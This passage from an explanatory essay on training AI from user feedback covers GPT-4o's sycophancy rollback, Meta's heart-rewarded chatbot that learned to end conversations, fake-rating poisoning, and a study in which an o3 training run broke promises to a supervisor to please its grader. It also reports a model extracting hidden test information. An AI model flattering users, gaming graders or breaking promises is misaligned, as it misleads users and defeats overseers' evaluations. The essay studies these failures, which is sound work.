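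A rigged leaderboard rank misleads the people who choose models or decide which version to release, as faked installs misled Uber's marketing staff. The faked votes behind that rank become a faked reward for a learning system only if a developer also trains a model on them.

### When the approval is genuine

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

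OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably increased the flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much the ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

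OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. But the measures in such trials include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. An advertiser makes a similar mistake when it checks a bidder's results by counting the conversions that trained the bidder. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

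Meta had a milder version of the problem when it trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions from users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which Meta AI responses would get a heart. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts each. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them. It also said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. Its average helpfulness score fell by 16%.

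Nobody needed to fake a rating in either case, so both are the older kind of specification gaming, like the boat that circled to collect points.

Meta's method could nevertheless give someone who fakes hearts considerable influence. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, but Han and colleagues selected their million training examples so that one in ten had one. A message with a heart was therefore more than 100 times as likely to enter the training data as one without. A thousand fake hearts in that set would make up 1% of its positive examples. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They filtered the data for this reward model only lightly and relied on separate rewards for safety and helpfulness to limit the damage.

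### Models that follow the grader

In these examples, the model learned habits that had earned approval. A more capable model might also learn that a process, called the grader, scores its work in training, and adjust its behavior to whatever the grader seems to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves like one trying to help users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

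Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy writes in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking in this setting.

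The researchers applied this test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law at later stages. The results changed much less for conflicts between two of those other authorities.

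Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. According to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the other way around.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
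|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a report gave similar results. But in two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed, and Højmark and colleagues don't know why. Their results come from unfinished versions of a model, not the o3 that OpenAI released with safety training.

In this experiment, the researchers changed only what the documents said about the grader, and the late version's behavior changed with it. No outsider took part, and nobody supplied a fake reward.

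Reward-seeking would matter more if outsiders could influence what the grader approves, for example because the grader had learned from users' ratings. An attacker like the one Hillel and colleagues simulated has to promote each false claim separately. But a reward-seeking model might apply what it had learned about the grader to tasks the attacker never rated, so the same number of fake ratings could do more harm. The model might also behave well in safety tests because it expected their graders to reward good behavior, which would make the harm harder to find. This is a prediction from two sets of results, since Højmark and colleagues did not test fake ratings and Hillel and colleagues did not measure reward-seeking.

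### How the two domains differ

Both a bidder and a chatbot can learn from fakes, but their surroundings differ in ways that affect how much damage the fakes do.

| | Ad bidding | Chatbots trained on user feedback | Public leaderboards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who profits from faking? | A site or network, paid from the bidder's own spending | Nobody directly; the attacker needs a gain from elsewhere | A developer, through publicity and sales, or a bettor |
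| How fast does the system update? | A new bid for every auction, with the multiplier adjusted about every 30 minutes | Weeks or months between major versions | As the site counts new votes |
| Is there a later, verified outcome? | Often, such as a customer's payment | Rarely for conversation; sometimes for code and mathematics | No, the vote is the final measure |
| Do people review the data first? | Seldom, beyond automated filters | Sometimes | Mostly automated checks |

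The most important difference is that a bidder pays the site that fooled it, while a chatbot doesn't pay the users who rate it. A dishonest user would have to profit some other way, perhaps by trading on false financial news that the chatbot repeated. Such a user is closer than a fraudulent site to the attacker with a limited budget in the theorems about manipulated rewards. The lack of direct payment may be one reason why fraud against advertisers is an established business while the evidence of faked ratings comes from experiments.

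Infrequent updates give developers time to remove fake ratings. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and Meta deployed eight versions of its social chatbot between August 2024 and April 2025. If either company discovers a batch of fake ratings ten days after receiving them, it may still be able to delete them before the next round of training. An automated bidder could have adjusted its multiplier hundreds of times in those ten days. But a bad chatbot update, once released, can reach every user within a day or two.

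Conversations seldom have an outcome as clear as a payment. Han and colleagues tested whether hearts predicted which new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, but this is only a correlation, and fake accounts can stay active too. Nie and colleagues compared new versions with old ones in seven-day trials on random groups of users. The reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet in the trial a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. The trial showed that the reward model had become unreliable, although engagement is itself only a proxy for whether the chatbot helped anyone.

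Code and mathematics are easier to check, because a program can run tests or compare an answer with the correct one. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training on such rule-based rewards uses no preference labels from outside, so an attacker has none to fake. The model can still game the check without an attacker. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests.

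Human review could catch fakes that automated filters miss. Nie and colleagues found user reactions noisy even after extensive filtering, so they took their main reward from trained annotators and gave the reactions a smaller role. They also capped each chatbot character at 3% of the conversations selected for training. The cap was meant for balance, but it would also limit how much anyone could add by flooding one character with fake chats. Reviewers can only help if the company acts on their doubts. OpenAI failed to do so with GPT-4o, but has since committed to blocking a release because of such doubts, even when the trial with users looks good.
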